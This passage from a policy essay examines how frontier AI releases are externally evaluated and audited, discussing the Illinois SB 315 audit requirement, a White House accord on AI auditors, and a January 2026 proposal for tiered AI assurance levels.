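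Errors in the two kinds of test also tend to have opposite effects. If a technician sets up a pump test badly, the flow will usually read low, so the crew will investigate a pump that may be sound. If an evaluator sets up a capability test badly, the score will also be low, but a low score counts as a pass, so a rushed or underfunded evaluation tends to favour release.

All of this makes a test score weaker evidence. That is a reason to be cautious about calling evaluators "verifiers", but it also makes outside judgement of the whole argument more important. If a result of 8% is less trustworthy than a measured flow of water, the argument depends more on the scenarios, the safety margin and the final decision about risk, which evaluators do not have to check. METR's verdict on Anthropic's automated research report showed that such a judgement is possible even when the science is unsettled.

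### The annual audit in Illinois

American law may provide some of the missing scrutiny. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The yearly audits begin in 2028.

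The audit duty applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the developer and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers with less revenue are therefore exempt, even if their models are dangerous.

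Each covered developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Charnock and colleagues quote the Act as requiring the framework to describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. Under this wording, a developer has to explain its approach to outside testing but may not have to arrange any. The Act does require a yearly audit of the developer's compliance with this section.

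According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor evaluates whether the company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The public gets a summary, and regulators get a redacted version of the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work as intended.

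This is mainly a process inspection. In the cyber example, the auditor could discover that the developer had skipped a promised test or quietly moved the boundary from 20% to 25%. It could also find that nobody responded to the blocking software's alarms, which an evaluator testing the model remotely would miss. But it might not have to ask whether 20% was a sensible boundary. Major Holden made the same complaint about rail audits. A broad reading of "material gaps" might cover that question.

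A yearly audit also does little to control individual releases. A developer could launch a model in February and replace it in October before the auditor had looked at either. A company subject to both the Code and the Illinois Act would have outsiders test its models and audit its compliance, but it could still release a model based on a safety argument that no outsider had judged.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

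On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
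2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Unlike the Code's duty of external evaluation, the accord usefully covers controls during training, when a developer may already be using a powerful model internally. The auditor can also report to the board committee any findings that managers would rather ignore. In the cyber example, an auditor could examine the blocking software and the staff behind it, but would not necessarily judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

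The commitments are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce them. The accord has one page of text and one page for signatures, which leaves little room to define independence or say what an auditor may see.

The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) later agreed on dates. Each is to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for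 finishing their work.

The companies will therefore have auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. This could help if the auditors comment on the drafts, much as AsBos do their best work when they start early. But the companies might also write the standards alone and have the auditors check compliance later.

A compulsory government test before release would deal with timing more directly, but it could have its own weaknesses. Under one proposal, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the test but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

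### The January 2026 auditing proposal

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues comes closer to judging the whole argument. An auditor would examine the company as well as the model, verifying the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues warn against testing one component in isolation and treating the result as a finding about the organisation's risk. Taking a good score in the cyber test as proof that the release is safe would be roughly the same mistake.

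They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for the most capable models. The second level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of risks across the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

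Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the developer's. In the cyber example, they could reject the 20% boundary or replace the simulated network with a harder one. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full report. The public might get a summary or a redacted version.

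The proposal also deals with the speed of change. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. A finding on the cyber claim, for example, might lapse as soon as the developer connected the model to a new hacking tool. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change quickly, major events such as a new release would trigger further reviews, and auditors would examine slower-changing matters such as governance at longer intervals.

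For quality control, Brundage and colleagues want accreditation with several tiers and specialisms, and a nonprofit body that could revoke it. They would use insurance and government purchasing to encourage companies to take part. Those incentives might work on a developer that wants public contracts, but they are weaker than a law that forbids operation without an accepted safety case.

Several contributors belong to organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. Taking part did not commit them to every claim in the proposal. The proposal states the limits of present methods. It would tie reviews to new releases, but it leaves open whether a release must wait for its review. If the developer of the cyber model has to wait, the auditor can affect the release. Otherwise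 attackers may have the model before the auditor has finished checking the 20% boundary.
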